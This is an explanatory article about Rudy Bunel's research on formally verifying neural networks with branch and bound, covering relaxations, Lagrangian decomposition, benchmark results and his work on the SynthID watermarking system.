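# Rudy Bunel and branch-and-bound verification of neural networks

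## Who is Rudy Bunel, and what does it mean to verify a neural network?

Rudy Bunel is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind who works mainly on the formal verification of neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, whose values are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Formally verifying a network means proving that it satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set, or finding an input that violates the property. Bunel began this work during his doctorate at the University of Oxford, where he co-wrote *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017). The paper showed that several verifiers other researchers had built with tools from automated logic were special cases of branch and bound, an optimisation method that splits a problem into smaller ones and discards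 those that cannot contain the answer.

Networks need verification because they can fail in ways that their usual performance doesn't suggest. In an example from a Google DeepMind blog post (2019), a classifier recognises a photograph of a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence, but labels it a race car with the same confidence after each pixel is changed by at most 0.0078, too little for a person to notice. For a given picture, a verifier has to either prove that no such change exists or produce one.

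### From Oxford to DeepMind

Bunel did his doctorate in engineering science at Oxford. The Torr Vision Group, Philip Torr's computer-vision laboratory, lists him among its graduated doctoral students. The list also includes M. Pawan Kumar and Pushmeet Kohli, his co-authors since 2016. Kohli was already at DeepMind when the three published on verification in 2017.

His first papers were on other subjects. *Efficient Continuous Relaxations for Dense CRF* (2016), written with Alban Desmaison, Kohli, Torr and Kumar for the vision conference ECCV, deals with conditional random fields (CRFs), models that label all the pixels of an image jointly. In a dense CRF every pixel interacts with every other, so the most probable labelling is hard to find. A continuous relaxation makes the search easier by allowing fractional labels. In a follow-up, *Efficient Relaxations for Dense CRFs with Sparse Higher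 Order Potentials* (2018), Joy, Desmaison, Bunel and colleagues explained that such relaxations were accurate but that the algorithms for solving them scaled poorly with the number of pairwise connections. A filtering technique made the algorithms efficient.

Bunel's other early papers were about computer programs. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016) and *Learning to Superoptimize Programs* (2017), both with the same four colleagues, used machine learning to make code more efficient. Superoptimising a program means searching for a faster one that computes the same thing. For the 2018 ICLR conference, he worked with Matthew Hausknecht, Jacob Devlin, Rishabh Singh and Kohli on program synthesis, the task of generating a program that meets a specification. Their method combined the programming language's grammar with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

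By then he had turned to verification. In his thesis, *Formal verification of neural networks*, which the bibliography dblp dates to 2019, he collects that work and argues that the way to verify a network is to treat the question as an optimisation problem. Another bibliography site, rankdblp, lists his papers on the subject up to 2024, often written with Kumar, the DeepMind researcher Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Alessandro De Palma, who was at Oxford when they began.

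He has also worked on SynthID, Google's system for watermarking AI-generated media. Gowal and Kohli (2023), in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, credit him as one of six key research and engineering contributors to the original image tool. He was also a core contributor to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system at length. An encoder network alters the pixels of a finished image too slightly for people to see, and a decoder network detects the alteration and can recover a short message from it. The two are trained to succeed on average across images and random edits such as cropping, rotation and compression. The team tests robustness by applying 30 basic edits and measuring how many marked images the decoder misses when its threshold lets it wrongly flag one unmarked image in a thousand. These tests are not formal verification, but the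 paper does give a statistical guarantee. By comparing the decoder's score with scores from a held-out calibration set, Google can cap the rate of false alarms, provided that new images resemble the calibration images. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible against an attacker who searches for an edit that removes the mark, and they aim to make such attacks difficult. The detector is now open to everyone, according to Google DeepMind's current product page, *Google SynthID*. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, reports that Google says it has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, and 240,000 years of audio.

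### The verification problem

Verification proves a claim about every input in a set, rather than measuring an average, so it requires an exact statement of both the claim and the set. Bunel and colleagues start from a network f, a bounded set of inputs C and a property P of the network's output. The task is to prove that P(f(x)) holds for every x in C. The property and the input set together make up the specification.

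Robustness to small changes fits this form. Let a be a picture with a known correct label. The input set is the perturbation ball around a, which contains all pictures that differ from a by at most ε in every coordinate. For the sloth, ε would be 0.0078. A classifier computes one score for each label and picks the label with the highest score, so the property is that the correct label's score is at least as high as every other score.

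This question can be reduced to one about a single number. Suppose there are only two labels, sloth and race car. A final layer added to the network subtracts the race-car score from the sloth score, so the enlarged network has a single output, called the margin. The original network scores "race car" higher exactly where the margin is negative, so it is enough to find the smallest margin in the ball. If that minimum is positive, the property is true, and the sloth score exceeds the race-car score by at least that amount throughout the ball. If it is negative, the picture that produces it is a counterexample. For any property of the form c·f(x) ≥ b, where c is a list of weights and b a constant, the added layer computes c·f(x) − b instead.

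With a thousand labels, all 999 margins have to stay non-negative, which is the same as requiring the smallest of them to stay non-negative. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers u and v as −max(−u, −v), using a max-pooling unit, a standard component that outputs the largest of its inputs. Max-pooling units also handle properties joined by "or", which only require the largest margin to be non-negative. Bunel and colleagues use these units to convert any combination of linear inequalities on the output, joined by "and" and "or", into the sign of one minimum. The conversion makes no problem easier to solve, as they acknowledge, but it lets one procedure handle properties that earlier work had to split into separate queries.

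Their framework covers piecewise linear networks, whose input set can be divided into flat-sided regions so that the network is linear on each one. These include networks built from fully connected or convolutional layers, max pooling and ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged). The framework does not cover networks with smoothly curved units such as the sigmoid or tanh.

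### Why testing cannot settle it

Anyone can sample inputs from C and compute the margin at each. A negative margin ends the matter, because it is a counterexample. A long run of positive margins proves nothing, as a very small network is enough to show. Take a single input x between 0 and 1 and three ReLUs, combined as

t(x) = max(x − 0.500, 0) − 2·max(x − 0.501, 0) + max(x − 0.502, 0),

and let the margin be 1 − 2000·t(x). The function t is zero except for a narrow tent between 0.500 and 0.502, where it rises to 0.001. The margin is therefore exactly 1 almost everywhere, and −1 at x = 0.501. Tests at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 all pass with the full margin. A thousand random tests miss the failing stretch, which is 0.001 wide, more than a third of the time. Gradient descent, which follows the slope downhill, gets no help either, since outside the tent there is no slope to follow.

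That network has one input, but a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, and trying just two values for each pixel would take about 10^236 tests. Gradient-based search is far better than blind sampling at finding counterexamples in real networks, but it cannot certify that the lowest point it has reached is the lowest possible. Bunel and colleagues say that a verifier must show that no counterexample can exist, and that failing to find one is not enough.

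The ReLUs make this difficult. If each ReLU were fixed as on or off, the margin would be a linear function of the input, and finding its minimum would be a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even at large sizes. But each ReLU has two states, so 300 of them allow up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Many combinations never occur for any input, and a good method can rule out many others at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. The problem is NP-hard, a result Bunel and colleagues cite from Katz and colleagues' work on Reluplex, an early verifier. A method that solved every instance quickly would therefore also give quick solutions to many logic, scheduling and routing problems for which no fast method is known.

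Some logic problems can be turned into questions about a network's output. In these problems, the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or z", each on three true-or-false variables. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The expression 1 − max(1 − x − y − z, 0) reaches its highest value, 1, exactly when x, y and z add up to at least 1. For "not z", 1 − z replaces z. Two more ReLUs per variable compute |x − ½|, which reaches its highest value, ½, only when x is 0 or 1, and this rules out values in between. The network adds up all these expressions and subtracts the sum from the total of their highest values. Its output is never negative, and it is zero only at an assignment that satisfies every condition. A method that can decide whether the output of any such network stays above zero can therefore solve any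 such logic problem.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a verifier can still settle a particular network in seconds, and researchers had verified some non-trivial networks before Bunel started. But on some inputs, every verifier has to give up speed, soundness or completeness. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it accepts. A program that always answered "don't know" would be sound but useless, while one that printed "verified" after finding no violations in a million samples would be unsound, because it could have missed a counterexample.

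Many methods calculate a lower bound, a number that the margin provably cannot go below. If the lower bound is positive, the property is true, so these methods are sound. They are incomplete because the bound can be too loose to prove a true property. If the true minimum is 0.1 but the method can only establish that the margin stays above −0.2, the property holds and no counterexample exists, yet the method cannot prove it. Bunel and colleagues excluded methods that can end this way from their 2017 comparison. Branch and bound splits the problem until the bounds are tight enough to decide. This can take a long time, and a complete verifier that runs out of time also leaves the property undecided.

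### Why Bunel argues for verification

Bunel and colleagues begin their 2017 paper by observing that neural networks did well in many applications but had made little headway in safety-critical ones. They attribute this mainly to the networks' reputation as black boxes with unpredictable behaviour. Developers judged a trained network mostly by its results on held-out test data. To show the limits of this approach, they quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Their example of an application that needs more than testing is the self-driving car.

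The abstract of *Formal verification of neural networks* has a slightly different emphasis. It presents verification as urgent because neural networks are already used in a growing number of applications, and the aim is to establish that certain properties of a network always hold. In both places, Bunel argues for verification on the grounds of dependable engineering. No talk or interview has been found in which he takes a position on AI risk or governance.

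The 2017 paper describes existing methods as far from scaling to realistic networks. Bunel's thesis abstract names two obstacles: the methods could handle only a narrow range of networks and properties, and they could finish only on small networks. The thesis offers more general methods to address the first, and better heuristics for guiding the proof and faster optimisation algorithms to address the second, with speedups of an order of magnitude.

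## How does branch and bound prove a property of a network?

Branch and bound works because a lower bound that is too loose over a whole input set may be tight enough on smaller pieces of it. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published the method in 1960 for discrete optimisation problems. Bunel, Lu and colleagues fully described how to apply it to neural networks in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2020). Their article extends the 2017 paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018.

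### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of unsettled subproblems, which at the start holds only the original problem. It then repeats five steps:

1. Take a subproblem off the list.
2. Split it into parts that together cover it.
3. Compute the margin at one or more inputs in each part. If any margin is negative, stop, because that input is a counterexample.
4. Compute a lower bound on the margin over each part. Discard the part if the bound is positive, and otherwise add it to the list.
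5. If the list is empty, stop, because the property is true. Otherwise return to step 1.

The general algorithm searches for the exact minimum and discards a part when its lower bound exceeds the lowest value found so far. Verification requires only the sign of the minimum, so comparing each bound with zero is enough.

Step 2 can divide the input set, for instance by halving the range of one input. It can also split on a ReLU, which fixes how the ReLU behaves in each part. In one part the ReLU's input is at most zero and its output is zero, and in the other its input is at least zero and passes through unchanged. Fixing every ReLU leaves only a linear program, so a search that splits on ReLUs always ends. However, it is only practical if the verifier can discard most parts long before every ReLU is fixed.

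### A network small enough to check by hand

Bunel and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

y = −max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ − x₂, 0)

Both inputs range from −2 to 2, and the property is that y is always greater than −5. The two ReLUs are never both positive, so y is −|x₁ + x₂|. Its true minimum is −4, at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the property holds. On a real network nobody can find the minimum by inspection, so a verifier has to compute a bound.

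The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a range of possible values forward through the network, one layer at a time. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 4. The second ReLU has the same output range, which gives y ≥ −8, too low to prove the property. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the link between the two ReLUs, so it includes the case where both output 4 at once.

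The verifier next halves the range of x₁. When x₁ is between 0 and 2, the first ReLU can still reach 4 but the second can reach only 2, so y ≥ −6. The other half has the same bound by symmetry. Because −6 is below −5, both halves go back on the list, and the verifier halves the range of x₂ in each. In the quarter where both inputs are at least 0, the second ReLU is always off, so y ≥ −4. In the quarter where x₁ is at least 0 and x₂ is at most 0, neither ReLU can exceed 2, so y ≥ −4. The other two quarters have the same bounds by symmetry. All four bounds are above −5, so the list is empty and the property is proved.

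### The triangle relaxation

A better bounding method can make the splits unnecessary. A relaxation is an easier problem that allows everything the real network can do and some things it can't, so its minimum is a valid lower bound. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced one for ReLUs that many later verifiers use. Suppose a ReLU's input z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The relaxation replaces the equation x = max(z, 0) for its output x with three inequalities:

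x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of x against z, the three inequalities enclose a triangle whose lower two sides are the ReLU itself. They are all linear, so a linear program can minimise the margin over the whole relaxed network. The triangle is the tightest such region for one ReLU considered alone.

For the small network, l = −4 and u = 4 for both ReLUs. The third inequality limits the first output to (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2 and the second to −(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2. When the two are added, the inputs cancel and the total is at most 4. The relaxation therefore gives y ≥ −4 and proves the property without a split. (The 2020 article prints −3 as the refined bound, which can't be right, since y is −4 at (2, 2).)

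Another option is to describe the ReLU exactly, with a switch d that must be 0 or 1. The constraints are x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ u·d and x ≤ z − l(1 − d). Setting d = 0 forces x to 0, and d = 1 forces x to equal z. This turns verification into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for these programs. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle. As a baseline, Bunel and colleagues computed l and u with the triangle relaxation and gave the exact program to the commercial solver Gurobi. They called this combination MIPplanet.

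### Reluplex and Planet as special cases

The two verifiers that Bunel and colleagues examined most closely came from automated logic, and neither looks much like the algorithm above. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear programs, to search directly for a counterexample. It gives every quantity in the network a value, allows some of the values to be inconsistent, and repairs them one at a time.

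On the small network, Reluplex looks for a counterexample, where y is −5 or less. Starting from all zeros, it sets the ReLU outputs to 1 and 4, which is wrong because both ReLUs have inputs of 0. It repairs the second ReLU by raising its input to 4, which requires moving both x₁ and x₂ to −2. The first ReLU now has an input of −4 and an output of 1, so it needs repair too. Since no counterexample exists, the repairs could continue forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases when its count reaches five. If the first ReLU is off, the second would have to output 5, but its maximum is 4. If the first is on, the second must be off, so the first would have to output 5, which it can't do either. Neither case allows a counterexample, which proves the property.

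Planet, Ehlers' verifier, uses a SAT solver to assign on and off states to the ReLUs. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. After each round of assignments, a linear program checks whether the triangle relaxation still allows a counterexample. If it doesn't, Planet rules out every assignment that contains those states.

Bunel and colleagues show that both tools are branch-and-bound methods, because they split on ReLUs and use a relaxation to discard parts of the problem. The table lists them alongside four variants that the team built.

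| Method | Next subproblem | How it splits | Relaxation behind the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | no priority | the ReLU it has repaired too often | x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ u |
| Planet | no priority | a ReLU, with no special ranking | triangles, built once |
| BaB | lowest bound first | halves the input with the widest range | triangles, rebuilt for each part |
| BaBSB | lowest bound first | halves the input with the best estimated gain | triangles, rebuilt for each part |
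| reluBaB | lowest bound first | the first undecided ReLU | triangles, rebuilt for each part |
| BaBSR | lowest bound first | the ReLU with the highest score | triangles, from cheaper estimates of l and u |

Reluplex's relaxation is looser than Planet's because it caps the output at u regardless of the input. On the small network, it allows both ReLUs to output 4 at the same time and gives −8, which is no better than interval arithmetic.

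An anonymous reviewer of Bunel and colleagues' conference paper was lukewarm about its novelty, writing that the algorithm was standard in optimisation and only its application to verification was new. The reviewer also doubted how naturally Reluplex fits, since keeping a full set of values and repairing it is typical of local search, which optimisation researchers treat as a separate class of method. The 2020 article treats the repairs as a way of carrying out step 3, the search for an input with a negative margin. That works formally, but it does little to explain why Reluplex is fast when it is. In a small example that Katz and colleagues work through, the repairs find a solution without splitting. Both tools also use conflict analysis, which the generic algorithm lacks. It traces a contradiction to the few splits that caused it, so that the solver can rule out the same combination elsewhere.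 The framework is most useful for showing which parts of a verifier can be swapped, and Bunel's team used it that way.

### The aircraft test

The main test in the 2018 paper used networks from Katz and colleagues, who had worked with a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. One property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead in a specified range of positions. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in just under eight hours altogether. It took about four and a half days to prove another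 property for 41 networks, and ran out of time on four more.

BaBSB was the strongest of the new methods. To choose which input's range to halve, it tries each input and estimates the lower bound on both halves with a fast formula by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. It then picks the input for which the lower of the two estimates is highest. With five inputs, it makes ten estimates per split.

Bunel's team ran the methods on 188 properties, using one processor core and a limit of two hours per property. Reluplex, the best existing tool, settled 79.26% of them within the limit. BaBSB settled 98.40% within one hour and reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. It had no such advantage on an easier set of 500 properties from a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions, where most methods, including Planet and Reluplex, finished within about ten seconds.

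Because the variants share most of their code, the team could see which changes mattered. BaB and BaBSB differ only in how they choose the input to halve. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB's method cut the number of subproblems about tenfold. Splitting on inputs rather than ReLUs made little difference. Rebuilding the triangles appeared to matter a great deal. reluBaB splits in the same way as Planet and uses the same relaxation, but it recalculates l and u for every part, and it did far better than Planet.

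The extra care made BaBSB slower on each subproblem, with an average of 1.81 seconds compared with 0.30 for Reluplex, 0.017 for MIPplanet and 0.0015 for Planet. It was faster overall because it needed far fewer subproblems.

Reluplex and Planet solved their linear programs with GLPK, a free package, while all the other methods used Gurobi, which is potentially faster. Bunel and colleagues ask readers to keep this difference in mind. Ehlers describes GLPK as less optimised and reports that Planet spends most of its time on linear programs. The difference in solvers doesn't affect the comparison between BaB and BaBSB, which both used Gurobi, but it weakens the one between Planet and reluBaB, which also differ in how often they rebuild the triangles. A faster solver would have let Reluplex get through more subproblems in two hours, so the hundredfold speedup can't be credited to the branch-and-bound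 design alone. But solver speed doesn't explain why BaBSB needed fewer subproblems.

### Splitting on images

Halving input ranges works for a network with five inputs, but for a small image with 784 pixels, BaBSB would need 1,568 estimates to choose a single split. The 2020 article also points out that a large network has many undecided ReLUs that could be split, and a method that only divides inputs never splits them.

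BaBSR splits on ReLUs instead, and its contribution is a cheap way to choose between them. Wong and Kolter's formula starts at the output and works back to the input in one pass, calculating a weight ν for each ReLU on the way. A positive ν means that raising the ReLU's output would lower the margin. If b is the constant the network adds to the ReLU's input, Bunel and colleagues define the ReLU's score as

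s = | min(p·ν·b, (p − 1)·ν·b) + h·max(ν, 0) |,  where p = u/(u − l) and h = −u·l/(u − l)

The number h is the height of the triangle at z = 0, where a real ReLU would output zero. The last term is therefore the amount by which the relaxation at this ReLU reduces the lower bound, and splitting the ReLU recovers it. The first term estimates how the contribution of b changes when the ReLU is off or on, and takes the worse case. The same backward pass computes ν for every ReLU, so BaBSR can score thousands at once and split the one with the highest score.

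The score is only an estimate because it assumes that a split changes nothing else in the network. In the small network above, b is 0, h is 2 and ν is 1 for both ReLUs, so each scores 2, but the relaxation already gives the true minimum of −4, so no split can raise it. The scores also don't help when they are all close to zero. BaBSR then chooses at random, with a preference for some layers over others.

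The team tested BaBSR on two networks that classify handwritten digits, one with 1,226 ReLUs and one with 4,804. Each property was that no perturbation in the ball around a test image changes the predicted digit. There were 1,200 properties for the smaller network and 1,000 for the larger, with a limit of one hour per property. A preliminary round used only properties that MIPplanet could settle within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB settled none of these in the same time, and BaBSB settled a few. Rebuilding every triangle had worked well for reluBaB on the aircraft networks, but it took too long on the digit networks.

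That left BaBSR, MIPplanet and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich. On the larger network, BaBSR clearly beat both. On the smaller one, it was well ahead of MIPplanet on easy properties, but its lead shrank as they became harder, and MIPplanet settled slightly more of the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect BaBSR's scores become less reliable after many splits. Each linear program took more than two seconds on the larger network, compared with 0.17 on the smaller one, so BaBSR may have run out of time there before its scores deteriorated. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment tested it directly. If it is right, BaBSR's clear win on the larger network partly reflects the one-hour limit.

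MIPplanet also performed best on TwinStream, a set of 81 small artificial networks. Each contains two identical copies of a random network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant. The property to prove is that the output is positive, which is true by construction because the output always equals the constant. Proving it is hard because the relaxation treats the two copies separately. Fixing a ReLU in one copy also determines its twin in the other, which BaBSR's score doesn't take into account. BaBSR and reluBaB did worst among the methods that split on ReLUs, and the methods that split on inputs did worse still. A compromise called BaBSRL, which uses linear programs to tighten the bounds of one layer after each split, did better than both. The team warns that these networks, whose weights are random, may not resemble trained ones. But units in the same layer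 of a trained network can also be correlated, and BaBSR has no protection against that.

### The cost of linear programs

Every method in the team's own family solves at least one linear program per subproblem, and the time this takes grows steeply with network size. If each program takes two seconds, a solver can complete at most 1,800 in an hour. Tightening l and u for all 4,804 ReLUs in the larger network could take up to 9,608 more programs per subproblem, which is why BaBSR uses rougher bounds. Bunel and colleagues say linear programming is the main bottleneck for branch and bound, and note that practical networks are often much larger than those they tested. They call for a solver that exploits the layered structure of neural networks, and suggest that graphics processors might compute tighter bounds efficiently.

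## How were the bounds improved, and who uses the framework now?

In the same year, Bunel, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues (2020) published a solver of the kind Bunel's team had called for. Their method, described in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, keeps the triangle relaxation but computes lower bounds from it faster. It works through the network layer by layer and runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Bunel and De Palma contributed equally to the paper.

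### Lagrangian decomposition

A general-purpose solver treats the relaxed network as one large linear program, although most of its constraints involve only neighbouring layers. Lagrangian decomposition cuts the network just before each layer of ReLUs and makes two copies of every number that crosses a cut. The layer before the cut calculates one copy, a, and the ReLUs after the cut receive the other, b. The pieces then have no variables in common, so the solver can minimise over each separately.

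The copies should be equal, but the separate pieces don't enforce this. The solver therefore adds a penalty ρ·(b − a) to the margin at each cut, where ρ is a list of adjustable numbers called multipliers, one for each ReLU. The minimum of this total, written q(ρ), is a valid lower bound on the margin for any choice of multipliers. In every case the relaxed network allows, a equals b, so the penalty is zero and the total equals the margin. Letting the copies differ adds more cases, which can lower the minimum but never raise it. The solver then searches for multipliers that make q(ρ) as high as possible.

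The small network from the previous section, y = −max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), needs only one cut. The property to prove was that y is always greater than −5. The two entries of a are x₁ + x₂ and its negative, while the two entries of b can take any values between −4 and 4. Minimising over both pieces gives

q(ρ₁, ρ₂) = −4 − 4|ρ₁ − ½| − 4|ρ₂ − ½| − 4|ρ₁ − ρ₂|

If both multipliers are zero, there is no penalty when a and b disagree, and the bound is −8, the same as interval arithmetic gave. Both entries of b are then 4, and a can be anything, say zero. To improve the bound, the solver adds a small multiple of b − a to the multipliers. A multiple of 0.1 makes both multipliers 0.4 and raises the bound to −4.8, which proves the property. The best multipliers, ½ and ½, would give the exact minimum of −4, but the solver can stop without finding them.

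Stopping a bound computation early is useful in branch and bound, where a rough bound is often enough to discard a subproblem. Bunel and colleagues point out that most methods based on linear programming give a valid bound only once they find the exact optimum. Gurobi's method can stop sooner, but each of its steps takes a lot of computation.

The steps of the decomposition take little computation. For a ReLU that could be on or off, the minimum is always at a corner of its triangle, so the solver compares three values. The remaining work is passing numbers forwards and backwards through the network's layers, as in ordinary training, which standard deep-learning software already does quickly on GPUs. A single GPU can handle several hundred of these linear programs at once.

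Bunel and colleagues describe two ways to update the multipliers. One takes simple steps like those in the example. The other, the proximal method, also penalises the square of the disagreement, so the solver can calculate the best step size instead of following a preset schedule.

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues had already used multipliers in a 2018 method that also gives a valid bound at any time. Their method separates each ReLU from the linear layer after it, so it needs two multipliers per ReLU. Bunel's team, which included Dvijotham, proved that putting half of those multipliers into the new formula always gives a bound at least as tight as the 2018 method's. If both methods run until they converge, they reach the same value, the minimum of the triangle relaxation, but decomposition gives better bounds in the same time.

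### How much faster it was

The team first compared the bounds on their own, using a network that classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Gurobi gave the tightest bounds but was extremely slow, and stopping it early made its bounds much worse without saving a comparable amount of time. Wong and Kolter's one-pass formula was very fast but loose. Given the same time, decomposition consistently gave tighter bounds than Dvijotham's method, and the proximal version was best on average.

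They then used each solver inside BaBSR on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The table shows the average time per property and the share of properties that timed out.

| Source of the bounds | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 s; 10.6% | 2,912 s; 50.7% | 3,007 s; 54.0% |
| Dvijotham's method | 427 s; 6.5% | 1,049 s; 20.0% | 509 s; 9.6% |
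| Decomposition (proximal) | 369 s; 5.8% | 891 s; 18.0% | 385 s; 6.8% |

On the deep network, decomposition was almost eight times as fast as Gurobi. The average time per subproblem fell from about ten seconds to about a quarter of a second. Gurobi ran on one processor core and processed subproblems one at a time, while the other methods ran on a GPU and processed 200 or 300 at once. Bunel and colleagues accept that the comparison may look unfair, but argue that parallelism is a large part of what their method offers. Dvijotham's method also runs in parallel, and it already achieved most of the speedup in the team's tests. Decomposition reduced the average time by a further 14% to 24%.

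De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) next built the solvers into a complete verifier called BaDNB, described in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. They also changed how it chooses which ReLU to split. BaBSR relies on a rough score, while BaDNB combines a score with dual bounds, both quick to compute. The new rule produced far fewer subproblems than earlier hand-designed rules, and without any training it performed about as well as a rule that Jingyue Lu and Kumar had trained by machine learning.

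BaDNB reduced average verification times by a factor of up to 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers. The speedup came from the new branching rule and other search improvements as well as the decomposition.

### Beyond the triangle

Lagrangian decomposition can't give a better bound than the triangle relaxation it starts from, however long it runs. Researchers call this limit the convex barrier. It exists because the relaxation uses only a ReLU's total input, not the separate values that add up to it.

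The first ReLU in the small network shows what this loses. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, its total input is 0, so it outputs 0. The triangle allows any output up to (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2, which is 2 at that point. Ross Anderson and colleagues derived a tighter relaxation that also caps the output at x₁ + 2 and at x₂ + 2. Since x₂ + 2 is 0 here, the output must take its correct value of 0. The triangle's upper limit is the average of these two limits, so it can never be stricter than both.

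The tighter relaxation has one such limit for every subset of a ReLU's inputs, and a hundred inputs have about 10^30 subsets, too many to list. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021), which De Palma led and Bunel co-wrote, presents two solvers that avoid listing them. Each limit is a sum with one term per input, and the subset determines which of two values each term takes. Picking the smaller value for every input therefore gives the strictest limit, so finding it takes a hundred comparisons for a hundred inputs.

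One solver, Active Set, keeps a short list of constraints, each with its own multiplier, and adds the strictest ones as it runs. A longer list gives tighter bounds but takes more memory. The other solver needs memory only in proportion to the size of the network. Like decomposition, both run on a GPU and can stop at any time with a valid bound. Complete verification was much faster with them than with earlier solvers for the same relaxation, and faster than with dual methods limited to the triangle relaxation. The extra tightness helps most on hard properties, where avoiding a split saves more time than it takes to compute the better bound.

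Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) approached the same weakness differently in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*. They kept the Lagrangian decomposition but described the values at each cut with zonotopes, flat-sided shapes that represent how several units vary together. This turns the verification of a deep network into many problems about two-layer networks. Their bounds were tighter and faster to compute than those from linear programming and earlier Lagrangian methods.

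### Semidefinite and nonconvex methods

Linear relaxations work well mainly on networks whose developers trained them to be easy to verify. For other networks, a semidefinite relaxation can be much tighter. It starts from an exact description of a ReLU with input z and output x:

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x(x − z) = 0

The last equation contains products of variables, which a linear program can't handle. The semidefinite method gives each product its own entry in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that any matrix of actual products meets. Because the matrix has an entry for each pair of units, it can represent relationships between ReLUs that the triangles can't. But a network with 5,000 units needs about 25 million entries, and early versions of the method worked only on small networks.

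*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) greatly reduced the memory that semidefinite programming needs. Sumanth Dathathri led the work, and Bunel was one of several co-authors. Their solver also adjusts multipliers. It never stores the full matrix, only the results of multiplying by it, which it computes by passing numbers forwards and backwards through the network. Its memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of units rather than its square.

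The team tested the solver on two networks that had no special training for verification. Verified accuracy rose from 1% to 88% on MNIST handwritten digits, and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. The solver is incomplete, so the network may also be robust on some of the remaining 60% of CIFAR-10 images.

Bunel was also the first author of another 2020 paper, *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*. It applies to problems where each variable must lie between two limits that depend on earlier variables, as a ReLU's output does in the triangle relaxation. The method writes each variable as (1 − θ) times its lower limit plus θ times its upper limit, and optimises θ instead. Keeping θ between 0 and 1 is easier than keeping the original variables inside all their limits. The new problem is not convex, so gradient descent could get stuck, but Bunel and his co-authors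 prove that the change preserves the global minima.

### From OVAL to α,β-CROWN

The Oxford group built its branching and bounding methods into a verifier called OVAL, which entered early editions of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. OVAL did not enter in 2025 or 2026, though the organisers still base some test problems on Oval21, an older benchmark named after the group.

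α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years, comes from a team led by Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In their description of it, the developers cite Bunel's 2018 paper for branch and bound. They kept the splitting, but for most problems they replaced linear programs with linear bound propagation. This method puts one straight line above each ReLU and one below it, then works back through the network to find a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. Minimising that function over a perturbation ball is easy.

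The α and β in the name are numbers that the verifier adjusts to tighten the bound. For a ReLU that could be on or off, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU, and α is that slope. When a split fixes a ReLU as on, its input must be at least zero, and β is a multiplier that adds this condition to the calculation. As with Lagrangian decomposition, every permitted choice of these numbers gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimize the numbers on a GPU and stop at any time.

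MN-BaB, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2022, also uses branch and bound with multipliers on a GPU. It mainly changes the relaxation, adding constraints that cover several ReLUs at once.

GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, extends branching beyond the piecewise linear networks of Bunel's framework. It divides the range of a unit's input, because a sigmoid or a sine has no on and off states to branch on. One competition benchmark tests networks that predict how to run a power grid, and uses trigonometric functions to check whether each prediction breaks the grid's physical limits. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the benchmark's 69 problems in 2026.

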